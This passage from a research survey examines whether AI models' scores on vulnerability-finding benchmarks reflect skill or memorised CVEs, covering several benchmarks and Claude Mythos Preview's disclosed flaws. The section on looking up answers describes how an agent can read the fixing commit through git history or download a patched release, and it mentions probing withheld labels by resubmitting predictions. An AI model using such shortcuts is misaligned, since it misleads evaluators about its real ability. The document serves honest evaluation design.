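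The mean F1 was 0.393 for the older CVEs and 0.437 for the newer ones. The difference of 0.044 has a 95 percent interval from −0.005 to 0.093, with a p-value of 0.075. This is weak evidence of a difference. It is even weaker than the p-value implies, because the calculation treats the 144 scores as independent when they are all based on the same CVEs. If a group of 192 CVEs happened to be unusually easy, many of the scores would rise together.

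Al Haddad and colleagues propose that models have learned outdated or conflicting reports about older flaws. This is plausible for exploitation, since a flaw with no known attack in its first advisory may have a published exploit a month later, and remembering the earlier report could lower a model's score. But they did not test what the models remembered, and two features of the study's design suggest other explanations.

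The answers to the question about mission and wellbeing weren't in any training data, because the researchers invented three organisations with high, medium and low stakes, put one in each prompt, and used its level as the correct answer. Gemini still did worse on the newer CVEs with every prompting method. Remembering the answers can't explain that drop, so either the two groups of CVEs must differ in some other way or the scores must vary considerably by chance.

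The answer key for the other three questions came from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and it can be wrong. Al Haddad and colleagues give the example of CVE-2019-2861, which CISA lists as having no known exploitation, though a public database contains at least a proof of concept. A model that remembered the published exploit and answered accordingly would be marked wrong.

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests nine models on 346 tasks in 12 simulated attacks on web applications. One of the 12 scenarios contains a zero-day with no public exploit or documentation, but one scenario is too few to measure the effect of novelty. In the stage where models gather possible weaknesses, the average overlap with the experts' list ranged from 0.05 to 0.61 across scenarios, so a low score on any one of them could have many causes.

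PentestEval shows that documentation can help a model that hasn't memorized it. In the gathering stage, models planned web searches and an automated system ran them. This process found 45 percent of the weaknesses on the experts' lists, but only 17 percent of those without a CVE number. PentestEval attributes the lower rate to scattered and inconsistent descriptions of such weaknesses.

### EVMbench: a test inside the training window

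EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec, does not allow a date split. It tests whether agents can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* presents it as both a measurement tool and a call for developers to use AI in their audits.

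EVMbench contains 120 flaws from 40 audits. Most come from public contests in 2024 and 2025, where reviewers compete to find flaws in a project's code. OpenZeppelin criticized the benchmark on 2 March 2026, pointing out that the best-performing models had training cutoffs between May and August 2025. These models had probably trained on the audit reports that supplied the answers. EVMbench disables web access, but this doesn't remove what OpenZeppelin calls "weight-level contamination", meaning information held in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

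The criticism is more serious because a contest report typically identifies the faulty code and explains the flaw in the same document. Pairings of this kind inflated scores in the code-generation experiments described earlier. But OpenZeppelin's argument concerns exposure, and doesn't show that a model recalled any of the 120 flaws or how many points recall would have added.

BlockSec, another blockchain security company, tried to replace the exposed cases. According to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*, it tested 26 combinations of model and agent software on 22 real attacks, all after mid-February 2026. None of the agents reproduced an exploit. On EVMbench, the best agent had exploited 72.2 percent of a selected subset of flaws.

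Memory is not the only possible explanation for the whole gap. The attacks differ from the contest flaws in more than their dates, since they succeeded against contracts already in use and may have required several steps. A result of 0 out of 22 is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 13 percent. OpenZeppelin and BlockSec sell audits, so they have a commercial interest in how well AI auditors appear to perform. A fairer test would compare new contest findings with old ones, using the same kind of contract and the same grading.

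### Why the cutoff is a leaky boundary

Disclosure dates are a poor guide to when information about a flaw first became available. The vulnerable code is often years older than its CVE, as with Heartbleed and CyberGym's first nine zero-days. A model may have been trained on a project's code long before anyone published the flaw, which can make the flaw easier to find than one in unfamiliar code.

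Fixes can also appear before advisories. The Heartbleed fix is dated two days before OpenSSL's announcement, and for other flaws the gap may be longer. JavaVulBench sorts its cases by the date of the CVE record, so a model could have trained on the fix for a flaw that counts as new. Sorting by the earliest of the fix, bug report and advisory dates would avoid some of these errors.

A fix made before a model's training cutoff can reveal a similar flaw that is fixed after it. Ding and Wu describe a case in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, in which the developers corrected a loop in one function but didn't fix a similar unsafe loop in another until a later commit. If a model's cutoff fell between the two commits, the second flaw would count as new, though the model could have learned almost everything it needed from the first fix. The audit identified 44 CyberGym tasks with an uncorrected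 duplicate of the flawed code and 45 with an uncorrected parallel branch.

The cutoff is uncertain too, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Knowing the cutoff month doesn't tell them how much material the developer collected from the preceding months, or whether later stages of training added newer documents. Al Haddad and colleagues left out CVEs from between their three models' cutoffs, but Gemini's cutoff was November 2023, and a CVE from later that month counted as new. Leaving a gap of several months on each side would be safer but would reduce the sample.

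Exposure before the cutoff is also uneven. The training data may contain little more than an advisory for a flaw disclosed a week before the cutoff, because most of the explanations came later. Both kinds of error make the "before" and "after" groups more alike. Suppose models score 60 percent on flaws they have been exposed to and 50 percent on equally difficult ones they haven't. If 90 percent of the "before" cases and 20 percent of the "after" cases were exposed, the scores would be 59 and 52 percent, a difference of 7 points instead of 10.

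Newer flaws may also differ in ways unrelated to exposure. Developers fix the easy flaws and adopt better tools, which could make the remaining ones harder to find. But Al Haddad and colleagues cite a study of code completion in which some models did better on recent code, possibly because other language models had written much of it. Neither effect has a predictable size, so a tester can't simply subtract it.

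Comparing two models with different cutoffs would deal with much of this problem. Only the model with the later cutoff could have flaws disclosed between the two dates in its training data. If its lead is larger on those flaws than on others, memory is a likely reason. Both models are tested on the same flaws, so a difference in difficulty between periods matters much less. CyberGym is too small for this comparison because only 29 of its tasks fall between the cutoffs of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and at the success rates in the table each model would solve two or three of them.

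## Can an evaluation be built from flaws no model has seen?

Test builders can make cases that no model has seen in exactly that form. They can move an old flaw into different code, keep switching to newly disclosed flaws, plant their own flaws in real software, or generate new samples and keep the answers secret. Each method reduces how much a model could recall, but none eliminates recall entirely.

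| Method | How builders make a case | What a model can no longer recall | What it may still recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplanting | Re-create a known flaw in another program, or in a later version of the same one | The exact code and the exact fix | The original flaw, and the host program without it |
| Refreshing | Take flaws from new advisories | The advisory and write-ups, if they came out after training | The project's older code and its earlier fixes |
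| Planting | Write a new flaw into a real project | Any record of this particular flaw | The project's clean code, and the old flaw that served as a model |
| Generating | Write new vulnerable and safe samples and withhold the labels | The code and the verdict | Common patterns of flaw |

### Moving an old flaw

ZeroDayBench (Lau et al., 2026) re-creates real CVEs in other codebases. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) lists it in a comparison of benchmarks as having 22 tasks in six languages, with five levels of information for the agent.

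Suppose an evaluation builder reproduces Heartbleed's missing length check in the code that handles a chat server's status messages. The new code doesn't contain the words "OpenSSL" and "heartbeat" or the two file names in the NVD entry. A model that remembers only those can't use them to find the flaw, but one that has learned to check such lengths still can. If the new code keeps the layout of the heartbeat request, however, a model might recognize the layout and recall the rest.

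Varying how much information the agent gets could help detect whether it remembers a flaw's location, since that memory helps most when there is no hint. If models did much better on originals than on ports when given no hints, but about equally well on both when given hints, remembered locations would be a likely reason. Twenty-two tasks are too few to measure this well, since an agent that solved 11 of them could have a true success rate from about 31 to 69 percent.

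*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) transplants more flaws but keeps each one in its original C or C++ project. In its 213 tasks, agents have to repair old flaws that were put back into later versions of the code. For each flaw, the researchers reversed the developers' fix and searched for the newest version where the reversed edits still applied. They then disguised the code around the flaw by renaming variables, rewriting loops, swapping blocks and operands, and adding distracting code. They also restructured some of it, for example by moving a condition into its own function. The published fix no longer applies, so an agent can't pass by repeating it word for word.

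For Heartbleed, this would mean deleting the bounds check from the last version of OpenSSL that had the heartbeat functions, then disguising those functions. But a model may have trained on the original code, with the check in place. If it remembers the complete function, it could notice that the check is missing without working out why the check matters.

### Did the agents remember the fixes?

Shen and colleagues disguised the code because agents' patches for public flaws often resembled the developers' own. They measured the resemblance with a score from 0 to 1:

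DiffBLEU = 0.3 × shared tokens + 0.3 × shared tokens with extra weight on keywords + 0.2 × shared syntax + 0.2 × shared data flow

The token terms compare the changed lines, treating added and removed lines separately and ignoring comments. The syntax and data-flow terms compare the code around the change. The researchers counted any patch scoring above 0.75 as memorized. In one case in the image library OpenEXR, the agent Codex added the same check as the developers in the same place, with a slightly different error message.

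They applied the score to SEC-bench, a set of 300 public flaws. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.3 percent of patches passed the threshold when it worked from an extract of the code, and 22.0 percent did when it worked as an agent in the full repository. The share rose from 10.7 to 27.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 13.0 to 24.3 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that the additional context helps a model recall the fix.

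But an agent can also run the program and test its patch, which makes it more likely to reach a correct fix without remembering the published one. Two correct fixes for a missing bounds check also tend to look alike. The researchers checked manually and found no false positives at the 0.75 threshold, but someone comparing two patches can judge only how similar they are, not how the model arrived at one of them. To separate memory from coincidence, a tester would need to know how often agents match the developers' fix for flaws too new to be in the training data.

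Transplanting the flaws did not noticeably lower the agents' success under SEC-bench's lenient grading, which checks only whether the supplied PoC still crashes the program. If recalled fixes had contributed much to that success, it should have fallen. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 percent of the tasks on SEC-bench and 97.2 percent on PatchBench. Its PatchBench score fell to 59.2 percent only when the researchers also tried other crashing inputs and checked that the program still behaved properly.

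However, the lenient test can't settle the question because it is too easy to pass. In mruby, a Ruby implementation, a compiler bug caused a crash later, in the component that runs the compiled code. An agent added a check at the point of the crash without fixing the compiler. The patch passed because the PoC stopped working, but writing it required neither memorization nor much analysis. A better test of memorization would apply the strict grading to each flaw in both its original and transplanted forms.

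### Switching to new flaws every month

N-Day-Bench draws its cases from GitHub's security advisories and adds new ones every month. According to Clauday's *N-Day-Bench* (2026), a model gets 24 shell steps to explore the vulnerable code and then writes a report on the flaw. It sees no patch or hints, and the flaws date from after its training cutoff. In the April 2026 run, GPT-5.4 scored 83.93 percent, GLM-5.1 80.13, Claude Opus 4.6 79.95, GPT-5.3 77.81 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.50.

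If the dates hold, the models can't have earned these scores by remembering advisories. The scores are more impressive if the grading required a working PoC, which is stronger evidence than a written report. AI Beat (2026) reports that the run had 47 cases, and 83.93 percent of 47 is 39.4, so the grader probably gave partial credit. With so few cases, a score of 80 percent could have a margin of error of up to 11 points, so the order of the top four models means little.

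Changing the cases every month also makes it hard to compare scores over time, since one month's flaws may be easier than the next month's. Running an older model on every new batch would show how much the difficulty varies. AI Beat does see an advantage in using advisories, because they include routine flaws such as SQL injection, whereas people who build cases by hand tend to choose flaws that interest researchers.

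A training cutoff doesn't reliably separate the flaws a model has seen from those it hasn't, as the before-and-after comparisons showed. *CVE-Factory* (2026) introduces LiveCVEBench, another collection that grows as new CVEs appear, and splits its cases at each model's release date instead. Nothing published after a model's release can have been in that version's training data, even if the developer's stated cutoff is wrong. But the "before" group then includes flaws from the months between cutoff and release, which the model may not have seen, and the "after" group is smaller. *CVE-Factory* also reports that the mix of vulnerabilities shifts considerably over time, so a difference in results between the groups may not come from memorization.

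### Planting flaws by hand

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 as a contest between automated systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the organisers wrote most of the flaws for the final by hand to avoid contamination, drawing inspiration from historical vulnerabilities. A few were real flaws that nobody had yet reported. The final had 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java, from 34 weakness classes.

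DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). One sentence in that account gives 68 percent as the share of *found* flaws that the teams patched, but that share is 80 percent (43 of 54). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave lower rates, 77 and 61 percent, because it used a total of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected.

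So automated systems can find most flaws in a set with no published answers, but we can't tell from this how well a language model would do alone. The figures combine the results of seven systems, each of which may have found far fewer flaws on its own. All seven also used fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Five teams started their fuzzers with inputs collected from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz. If a planted flaw closely resembled an old one, an input that had triggered the old flaw might also trigger the new one. The system would then be relying on a stored record of the old flaw, even though the language model had recalled nothing.

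In 30 of the 63 cases, the flaw was in a recent change to the code, and the system received that change to examine. This left much less code to search than a full repository, which could have up to 4.9 million lines. The size of a change also accidentally revealed whether it had a planted flaw, because changes with one ran from 163 to 1,407 lines and those without one ran from 3,200 to more than a million. A system earned no points for guessing correctly, since it had to supply an input that triggered the flaw, but it could have used the size to decide where to look.

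### Do planted flaws look out of place?

A model may also find a planted flaw because the edit doesn't fit the code around it. In *CyberForge*, Sriram and Manocha (2026) planted 1,034 flaws in 80 C and C++ projects as training material for security agents. They kept a flaw only if the altered program still passed its unit tests and an input triggered the flaw in the altered version but not the clean one. They found that their edits were about as localised as real CVE patches, judged against the ordinary variation among those patches.

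That check deals with one giveaway, but an edit of normal size can still have an odd style or purpose. The automatic generator in *Toward Scalable Automated Repository-Level Datasets for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) includes an AI agent that reviews each flaw for coding style and asks whether a developer could plausibly have written it. This may remove the clumsiest edits. Planting harmless edits with the same method would be a more convincing check. If a model flags those nearly as often as the flawed ones, it is detecting edits rather than vulnerabilities.

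Both projects also use planted flaws to train detectors. A model trained on thousands of them may learn to recognize signs of planting and do well on other benchmarks built from planted flaws, without getting better at finding the mistakes that programmers make.

Flaws are usually planted in well-known open-source projects, whose clean code a model may have memorized. The model could then find a flaw by comparing the code with what it remembers, as it could with a reversed fix. Testing it on the same kinds of flaw planted in private code would show how much memorization helps.

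Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues built 250 tasks by adding new vulnerabilities to repositories that each had a real CVE. Agents have to find and repair the new vulnerabilities without knowing what or where they are. The grading rejects the published fix for the old CVE, so an agent that recognizes the project and only applies the patch it remembers will fail.

### Generating samples and hiding the labels

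The Deception Benchmark, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, consists of code written for the test. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes a loop in which the builders generated a sample, tried it on leading models and made it harder if the models classified it easily. The benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 languages. Of these, 9,695 count towards the score, and about half of those are vulnerable.

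In 6,988 of the scored samples, a small fix separates a vulnerable version from a safe one. In the other 2,707, the environment varies instead. For example, the code may contain a real weakness that lets an attacker make the server send requests to internal systems, but a network rule supplied with the code blocks those requests.

AWS tested 12 models with a direct question and with a prompt that asked them to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Here are four of them:

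| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Flaws missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof required | Flaws missed, proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |

AWS concludes that models stop reasoning once they see a vulnerability pattern. Since the samples were new, the models must have been reacting to general patterns rather than remembered cases. Removing memorized cases therefore doesn't remove everything that can inflate a model's score. On a test with few safe samples, the first three models in the table would appear to find nearly every flaw.

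Discarding easy samples lowers a model's score by itself, so the low scores don't measure how well a model does without memorization. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 new samples correctly, and the builders discard 50 of those 80 as too easy. Its score drops from 80 percent to 60 percent (30 of 50), although neither its skill nor its memory has changed. The filtering may also be unfair to the models used to do it. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and smaller model, was more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol with both prompts, perhaps because the builders had kept the samples that stronger models got wrong.

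The labels also depend on review, because there are no working attacks to confirm them. Several reviewers examined each label independently, and AWS moved disputed samples to the unscored group. People then checked 100 scored samples and found no errors. That is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, which would mean about 290 wrong labels in the scored set.

AWS publishes the samples without their labels and mixes in 5,127 unscored samples. Users submit their predictions for scoring, as Help Net Security notes in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*. Withholding the labels makes it harder to train on the answers but not impossible, since anyone can download the samples, have experts or a strong model label them, and train on the result. Someone could also change a few answers and resubmit to see whether the score moves. A single changed answer would shift accuracy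 by only 0.01 points, so rounded scores would hide it, but changing a few hundred at once would reveal something about their labels as a group.

### What happens after publication

A new test becomes training data once it is public. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published 100 of their tasks with reference patches and kept 150 private. Across eleven agents, success rates on the two sets differed by an average of 2.7 points, ignoring direction. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones, and the public average was only about 0.7 points higher.

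No model should have had an advantage on the public tasks at that point, so these figures are a baseline. If later models show a much larger gap in favour of the public tasks, the increase will directly measure how much publication adds to a score. The increase will have to be large, or appear in many models, to be meaningful, because individual gaps already range from 7.8 points in favour of the public tasks to 6.3 points against. The private set won't stay completely private, since testing a commercial model means sending the code to its developer's servers.

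### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent may also look up the answer while it works, often in the repository itself. A copy made with Git, the standard version-control tool, normally contains the project's whole history, and going back to an old version doesn't delete the later ones. The agent can use a command such as `git log --all` to list the commit that fixed the flaw, then display it with another command. *DevOps-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for software maintenance, removed all Git data after reports that agents in the coding test SWE-bench could see future versions containing the solution.

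Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) take the same precaution in *VEX-BENCH*. They give an agent a project and the number of a CVE in a library the project uses, and ask whether the flaw affects the project. The agent gets only the files from one commit, in an isolated container without the project's history or the labels.

Even with the history removed, an agent that can install packages may be able to download a corrected release and compare it with the code under test. PatchBench turns off web search, and CWE-bench lets agents connect only to their own model.

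VEX-Bench can't cut off internet access, because reading about the CVE is part of the task. Shi and colleagues relied instead on answers that weren't online. Five annotators with security experience worked out the labels for the 75 cases, taking about half an hour per case. The cases come from public requests to update a library, but a request doesn't establish that the library's flaw affected the project, because a project may update even when it wasn't affected. The researchers also checked whether these requests gave answers away or whether models had memorized them, and found no meaningful evidence of either. They have since put the benchmark's data on GitHub. If the data includes the labels, an agent with web access could find them, so anyone repeating the test would have to block that page.

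## Does finding unknown bugs show that models are not recalling old ones?

A model that finds a flaw nobody has reported can't be recalling that flaw, because there was no advisory, fix or write-up to learn from. It may still be recalling a similar flaw from other code, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. A list of discoveries also can't replace a benchmark score, since nobody knows how many flaws the model missed.

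### Why Anthropic tested on unknown flaws

Anthropic made this argument in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had reached the top of most of their benchmarks, and that tests on known vulnerabilities make it hard to tell a new capability from a remembered solution. They therefore turned to zero-days, where in their view a discovery "must be genuine".

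When asked to exploit a set of known Linux kernel flaws, Mythos Preview referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs, for example for CVE-2024-1086. This is fairly direct evidence that a frontier model can draw on write-ups of a particular CVE. It doesn't show how much the walkthroughs helped, since the model might have written the same exploits without them.

For the zero-day search, the researchers gave the model a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, and asked it to find a security vulnerability. Each agent focused on a different file. The model could not look up an answer, and it could not recall one if the flaw really was unreported. But an old mailing-list complaint about a crash could contain most of the answer, even if nobody recognised the crash as a security problem.

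Such discoveries are no longer rare. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security company VulnCheck, counted 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. It combined Garrity's own record of Anthropic's disclosures with a census from the University of California, Berkeley. "AI-assisted" covers anything from a fully automatic search to a person using a model for help, so the count doesn't show how many models found alone. The count still makes it implausible that models can only repeat published cases.

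### Variants of old flaws

The best-known Mythos discovery shows how a newly discovered flaw can resemble a known one. CVE-2026-4747 is a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system, in the code that checks credentials for network file sharing. A function copies credentials from an incoming message into a 128-byte buffer, which has 96 bytes left after a 32-byte header. According to FreeBSD's fix (Johnston 2026, *rpcsec_gss*), the credentials can be up to 400 bytes long, and the function never checked that they would fit. An attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end of the buffer and take control of the machine.

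The bug Mythos found in FreeBSD, CVE-2026-4747, is almost the same mistake that MIT fixed in its Kerberos login software in 2007 as CVE-2007-3999. *Mythos 'Discovered' a CVE Already in Its Training Data* points out that the two patches are nearly identical and describes the find as "combinatorial creativity". flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* is more hostile and concludes that the discovery "was actually just retrieval". It traces both versions to code written at the University of Michigan in 2000, which FreeBSD imported in 2008 without MIT's fix.

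The shared ancestry makes recall possible, but it isn't evidence that the model used the 2007 fix. A missing length check before a copy is one of the most common mistakes in C, and a model could find it by applying the general rule. A tester could distinguish recall from applying the rule by giving the model equally simple overflows, some with a nearly identical published bug and some without. Nobody appears to have tried this with Mythos.

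Even if the model remembered the Kerberos fix, it still had to notice that a different program lacked the same check. Benchmark builders test this skill when they transplant a flaw, and security teams use it when they search for copies of a bug they have just fixed. The skill is useful, but success at it may not carry over to programs that don't resemble any well-documented code.

Other discoveries also have a known counterpart. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that AISLE ran on the whole FreeBSD kernel. Fort, who wrote the paper, founded AISLE, a security company that sells AI vulnerability detection. One of the bugs that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed existed because a fix from 2017 was missing, in the same subsystem as CVE-2026-4747. Fort mentions no counterpart for a second confirmed bug, a timing error in the same code that allows an out-of-bounds write.

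The other Mythos finds that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail look less like copies. In OpenBSD, a 27-year-old flaw in how the system handles network acknowledgements lets an attacker crash the machine. The crash requires three things: a missing check on where an acknowledged range starts, a comparison that goes wrong when the numbers are about two billion apart, and a write through a pointer that the program has just set to null. A model could have learned each part from old bugs, but it would still have to work out that one packet can trigger all three. Carlini and colleagues attribute language models' success partly to "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

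No one has published a count of how many AI discoveries are variants. Variants are common enough to matter, as the uncorrected duplicates in the CyberGym audit showed. Measuring their share would first require a definition. Sharing a weakness class isn't enough, because nearly every buffer overflow would then count as a variant. A stricter rule could require a shared code ancestor, or an earlier public fix that would work in the new place with only the names changed. Reviewers would then have to search for such a fix for each AI discovery and for flaws that people found without AI, since people also look for variants.

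### What a list of discoveries leaves out

A benchmark's builders know how many flaws it contains, so they can calculate the share a model finds, but nobody knows the total in real software. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings besides the acknowledgement flaw. Forty real flaws among those findings would be 80 percent of the total if OpenBSD contained 50 such flaws, but 1 percent if it contained 4,000.

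In *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rate systems on precision, noting that each reported result can be checked while the flaws a system misses are unknown. That makes sense for their purpose, but precision can't be compared with a benchmark's detection rate, because a system whose only report is a real flaw has perfect precision even if it misses a thousand others.

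Even a list of reports is hard to turn into a count of flaws. According to Garrity, Anthropic claimed 23,019 findings in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Mythos, but only 126 had become published CVEs. The rest may still be real, since maintainers need time to fix flaws. In April, fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities found by then had been fully patched.

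A second search of the same code can set a lower limit on how many flaws the first one missed. Fort claims that after Mythos found one low-severity CVE in the file-transfer tool curl, AISLE examined curl and obtained six more. If both searches covered the same code, Mythos found at most 1 of 7 known flaws. Fort has an obvious interest in this comparison, and the six are flaws that AISLE's system is good at finding.

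Running several models on the same targets gives a fairer comparison. Anthropic tests its models on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five grades, compared with roughly 250 to 275 each for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This shows that Mythos was better at causing crashes, but an entry point where it failed may have had no flaw.

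### Finding AISLE's discoveries again

A zero-day stops being a clean test once someone discloses it, because it can then enter the training data like any other CVE. Models trained before the disclosure still can't have seen the advisory.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE discovered in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. A model gets the project's code from before the fix, along with the names of one to seven files to examine, which always include the main vulnerable file. It doesn't see the CVE number, the description or the fix.

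The researchers count a flaw as found only if the report identifies its code path, underlying mistake, attacker-controlled condition and impact. Naming the right file or class of weakness is not enough. They use a larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, to judge the reports and do not tell it which model wrote each one.

They tested ten small or inexpensive models in a minimal analyzer that sends the files to the model, then has a model review each finding several times to remove mistakes. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws (68 percent) in at least one of four passes. On average, the models found about two thirds as many flaws in a single pass as in all four combined.

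| Language | Flaws | Median model | Best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

These are the four-pass results when the analyzer also wrote the model a short briefing on the code. The type of flaw doesn't fully explain the difference between languages. Authorization and authentication flaws are the only broad group present in all three languages, and within that group an average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript flaw, compared with 3.0 for each C flaw. Simecek and colleagues suggest that the evidence in C often lies outside the files the model receives.

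The pattern is weak evidence against recall. The C flaws come from OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server, which people presumably write about far more than the smaller web applications in the other two groups. If models had relied mainly on remembered advisories, they should have done better on the C flaws. But the C flaws may be so much harder that any help from memory isn't visible in the results.

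Simecek and colleagues accept that they can't exclude contamination, because the CVEs are public. They don't give the models' training cutoffs or the CVEs' disclosure dates, so we can't divide the 68 percent into flaws disclosed before and after each cutoff. According to AISLE's other publications, its system has searched real projects since mid-2025, so a model with an earlier cutoff can't have trained on the resulting advisories.

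There is a firmer limit on what the two GPT-OSS models, whose weights anyone can download, could have seen in training. AISLE was already using both in early April 2026, so they can't have trained on anything disclosed later. AISLE's list of CVEs grew from just over 180 at that time to 287 in July. GPT-OSS 120B found 52 of the 95 benchmark flaws and GPT-OSS 20B found 40, but the results don't show how many of those were among the later additions. The dataset and raw results are public, so someone could look up the dates and check.

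The 68 percent isn't a general detection rate either. An AI system had already found every flaw in the set, so the set leaves out flaws that such systems tend to miss. The model is also told which files to read, and the test contains no safe code. With the briefing, models reported about four distinct findings for each benchmark flaw they found, and nobody checked whether the other findings were real. All the researchers had ties to AISLE, which chose the flaws and designed the analyzer. They released the data so that others could check the selection and scoring.

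### Reproducing a Mythos discovery

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE and Semgrep both tried to find the FreeBSD flaw using other models. AISLE argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, while Semgrep argues that models work best when conventional tools first narrow the search. Each company sells the kind of product its conclusion favours. Vidoc Security, another vendor, ran a similar test.

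| Test | What the model received | Result on the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The faulty function and an explanation of its inputs | Found by 8 of 8 models |
| Semgrep | The faulty function | Found by the three flagship models in 24 of 24 runs |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Main finding correct in 2 of 40 runs, across five models |
| Fort, second test | The whole file, in a scanner with several rounds of review | Found in 13 of 18 runs, across six models |
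| Vidoc Security | An instruction to scan the named file for concrete, evidence-backed flaws | Found in 6 of 6 runs, across two models |

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the models the function and told them that it handled credentials from the network and that the length came from the incoming packet. These details point almost directly at the unchecked length. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the models also received hints about the type of bug. Fort describes the test as a narrow probe and doesn't claim that the models could have found the flaw unaided.

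A follow-up test showed that the perfect score meant little. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models both the flawed function and the corrected one, three times each. The models reported a vulnerability in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected one. Only GPT-OSS 120B was right every time.

Memory of this CVE is very unlikely to explain the pattern, although a model that recognized the function without remembering its fix would produce the same one. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026) dates the patch to 25 March, and Fort published his first test on 7 April. Two weeks is far too short to gather material about the patch, train a model on it and release the model. The models probably flagged the corrected code because the prompt led them to expect a flaw. A tester who finds the same pattern with Heartbleed would need to rule out this effect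 of the prompt before attributing the pattern to memory.

Semgrep used a plainer prompt, asking the models to find the vulnerability in the file. Given the whole file, GPT-5.4 made the right flaw its main finding in 2 of 8 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in 7 of 8, but only after reporting something else. Yet the same two models succeeded in all six of their runs in Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, where the prompt also named the file. The amount of code therefore can't explain all the differences. The instructions, the tools and the rule for counting a success may matter as much.

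Fort's second test supports this. His scanner received all 1,653 lines of the file with no function marked, but its prompts were tuned to look for memory errors in C, and it reviewed each finding in several rounds. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the corrected code. The result may still be fragile. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models, and both at first seemed to miss the flaw.

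The OpenBSD flaw was harder to reproduce, even with the search narrowed to one function. Of the eight models in Fort's test, only GPT-OSS 120B identified the full chain, while Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. In Semgrep's test, 4 of 40 runs identified all three parts of the flaw, but one of those, from DeepSeek R1, still classified the code as safe.

These experiments are also some evidence against the claim that Mythos merely retrieved the 2007 Kerberos fix. Other large models have probably trained on that fix too, since it had been public for almost 19 years. If having seen it were enough, they should have easily found the FreeBSD flaw when given the whole file, but in Semgrep's test they rarely did. The comparison doesn't rule out that memory helped, since Mythos may have memorized the fix better or been better at applying it.

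## Which weakness classes does contamination inflate most?

The evidence doesn't yet show which classes contamination inflates most. In the most relevant experiment, models did much worse on private code than on public code, and the gap was larger for access control flaws than for injection flaws. But the public and private sets contained different kinds of access control flaws, and the private set had only ten injection flaws.

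Models have read the most about the best-documented weakness classes. That exposure could inflate scores most on those classes, but it also teaches models to find such flaws, so a high score could reflect skill, memory or both.

### What "best-documented" means

CVE records are the easiest kind of documentation to count. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) covers 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025. The 25 top-ranked classes received 28,336 mappings (links from a record to a class), and one record can have several. Helme, whose company Report URI helps websites defend against cross-site scripting, used MITRE's raw data to count the records in each class. The table combines some of his counts with two columns from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The last column gives the number of CVEs in KEV, the US government's catalogue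 of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

| Class | What goes wrong | Records | MITRE's rank | CVEs in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | A web page runs an attacker's script in a visitor's browser | 7,303 | 1 | 7 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | An attacker's text becomes part of a database command | 3,758 | 2 | 4 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | The program never checks whether a user may do something | 2,190 | 4 | 0 |
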